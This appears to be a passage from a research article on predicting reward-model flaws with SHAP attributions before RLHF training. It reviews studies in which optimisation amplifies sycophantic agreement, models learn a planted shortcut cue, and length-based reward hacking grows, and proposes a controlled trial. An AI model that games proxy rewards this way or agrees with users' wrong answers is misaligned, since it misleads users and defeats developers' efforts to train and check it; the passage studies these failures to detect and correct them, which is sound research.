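The most direct test of a forecast concerns sycophancy. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored all the responses with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

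Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-n sampling to responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the measurement had predicted. The instruction-tuned model was also more sycophantic after PPO training, but they report that comparison only for all the prompts together.

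The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so a SHAP summary of the whole dataset might hide the one-third of prompts on which training would make the policy more sycophantic.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had become too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 account among reports that blame such regressions on overweighting short-term preference signals during post-training. This fits the idea that a fault in the reward reached users through optimisation, but a diagnosis made after the event doesn't show whether an attribution analysis would have caught the problem beforehand.

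### Two training studies without a learned reward model

Two studies from 2026 follow what reinforcement learning strengthens in more detail, but neither used a reward model trained on preferences.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems. A rule set the reward to 1 if the correct answer appeared inside a required marker and to 0 otherwise. To see what changed inside the main model, they trained one sparse autoencoder on the internal states of the starting model and all its checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

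Training mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks, the boundaries between steps, and mathematical delimiters. Features for the content of the problems, such as the objects and units in them, became weaker. The outputs changed in the same way:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the required marker | 9% | 53% |
| Correct answer inside the marker | 5% | 18% |
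| Correct answer in any format | 28% | 31% |

The rule names the marker, so anyone reading it could have predicted the first row. The paragraph breaks and step boundaries would have been harder to predict, because the rule doesn't mention them.

In the other study, *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in the training data. They trained a model to rate image quality and rewarded it when its rating came close to the average human rating. They also added a cue to each prompt, either a statement that the image came from a good or a bad source, or an irrelevant sentence repeated once or eight times. In one version of the training data, the cue matched the image's quality about 90% of the time. In the control version, they shuffled the cues. The table gives the rank correlation between the model's ratings and people's.

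| Cue and model | Cue matches quality | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Source description, before training | 0.727 | 0.407 |
| Source description, trained on matching cues | 0.881 | −0.027 |
| Source description, trained on shuffled cues | 0.823 | 0.819 |
| Repeated sentence, before training | 0.591 | 0.637 |
| Repeated sentence, trained on matching cues | 0.891 | 0.594 |
| Repeated sentence, trained on shuffled cues | 0.822 | 0.825 |

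The fall from 0.881 to −0.027 overstates what the model learned from scratch, because the starting model already gave higher ratings to images with a favourable description. Training on matching cues strengthened this tendency, and training on shuffled cues nearly removed it. The repeated sentence is clearer evidence of learning from scratch, because it hardly affected the starting model's ratings. After training on matching cues, the long version raised the rating of the same image by 0.59 points.

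Applying SHAP to the reward could not have revealed this shortcut, because the reward compared the model's rating with the human rating and did not take the cue as an input. The model came to depend on the cue because it predicted the human ratings in the training data. A developer therefore has to check the training prompts as well as the reward, for instance by testing whether any simple property of a prompt predicts which responses will earn high scores.

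### Repeating the attributions as the policy moves

The natural remedy for an analysis that describes only the starting responses is to repeat it on responses closer to those that training will produce:

1. Draw best-of-n samples from the starting policy.
2. Run a short pilot of reinforcement learning and sample responses from its first checkpoints.
3. Score the new responses with the reward model and refit the surrogate with them included, so that it covers the new range.
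4. Calculate SHAP values for each set of responses, always with the starting policy's responses as the background.
5. Compare the average contribution of each indicator from one set to the next, keeping its sign.

For a linear model, each feature's signed average SHAP value is always zero on the starting responses. It becomes useful on later responses, where the features' averages add up to the rise in reward since the start. The next table shows these averages for the length example, with quality capped at two standard deviations above average. The best policies for smaller and smaller β stand in for successive checkpoints.

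| β | Average contribution of quality | Average contribution of length | Length's share of the latest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 0.20 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.40 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 86% |

Once length supplies most of each new gain in reward, further training mainly makes responses longer. The last column shows this problem earlier than the totals do, because quality still accounts for most of the total rise even in the last row.

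Best-of-n samples take less compute than the other source, but they show only a small part of the shift that reinforcement learning produces. In the length example without a ceiling, the highest-scoring of 8,192 responses is only about 0.75 standard deviations longer than average, compared with 2 after reinforcement learning with β = 0.1.

Selecting responses can also have different effects from training. Singhal and colleagues tried two ways of making WebGPT responses longer without a learned reward model. Choosing the longest of eight responses gave an average length of 141 tokens, and simulated judges preferred the results to ordinary responses 48% of the time. PPO with a reward for length alone gave shorter responses, averaging 118 tokens, but the judges preferred them to ordinary responses 56% of the time. Training on length evidently changed something besides length, which a test on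 selected samples would have missed.

A developer should compare the two sources at equal reward instead of equal KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, but that the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both.

Early checkpoints show the effects of training itself, and a short pilot run may be enough to produce them. Gao and colleagues observed that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If response length changes in proportion to the square root of that divergence, it changes linearly with steps, so a run that will end with responses 2 standard deviations longer has already lengthened them by 0.2 standard deviations after a tenth of its steps. With 1,000 responses from each policy, the standard error of the difference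 is about 0.045 standard deviations, so the drift would be easy to detect. Du and colleagues found that about 86% of the strengthening of features took place in the first 50 of 600 steps.

In the same study, the features connected with reasoning changed later than those for formatting, so an early check could miss a harmful shortcut that was equally slow to appear. In another of the study's runs, the average response to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model had learned to give only the answer, yet it still wrote responses of normal length on held-out problems. Developers should therefore sample responses to both kinds of prompt and repeat the analysis later in the run.

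### The experiment that would settle the matter

To show that SHAP improves the outcome of training, researchers would need to run the same training with and without a correction that SHAP had suggested. A useful trial would compare four versions of one reward model:

- the original
- one with a correction for the dependency that SHAP and the follow-up tests identified
- one with a correction for the indicator that has the strongest plain correlation with the score
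- one with an equally large correction for an indicator chosen at random

The third version tests whether SHAP adds anything to a much simpler analysis, and the fourth tests whether any change of that size would have had the same effect. All runs should use the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm, penalty and number of steps. A correction can also narrow the spread of the rewards, which has the same effect as a larger β, so the researchers should compare the policies at several KL divergences, not only at the end of training.

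Before training, researchers should write down how far they expect each indicator to move under the original reward. Comparing these forecasts with the results would test how well they can predict the effects of training, separately from whether a correction works. The two need separate tests because a correction could fail even if SHAP identified the right dependency, or help even if the forecast was badly wrong.

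The main outcome should be human preference between the final policies, with some comparisons restricted to responses of similar length. To detect bias substitution, the trial should also track properties that nobody corrected. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes verbosity, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning as complementary strategies that widen the gap between the proxy and the true reward.

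Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. If the win rate typically varies by 2 percentage points between seeds, about eight runs per version give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. The trial therefore takes a lot of compute for large models but is feasible for small ones.

Researchers could start more cheaply with the design of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model replaces the human judges. They could add a bonus to the proxy reward model's training labels, such as extra credit for opening compliments, and give the model to a team that doesn't know what the bonus is. The trial would measure whether the team finds the bonus, how well it predicts the bonus's growth during reinforcement learning, and how much loss of gold reward the team's correction prevents.
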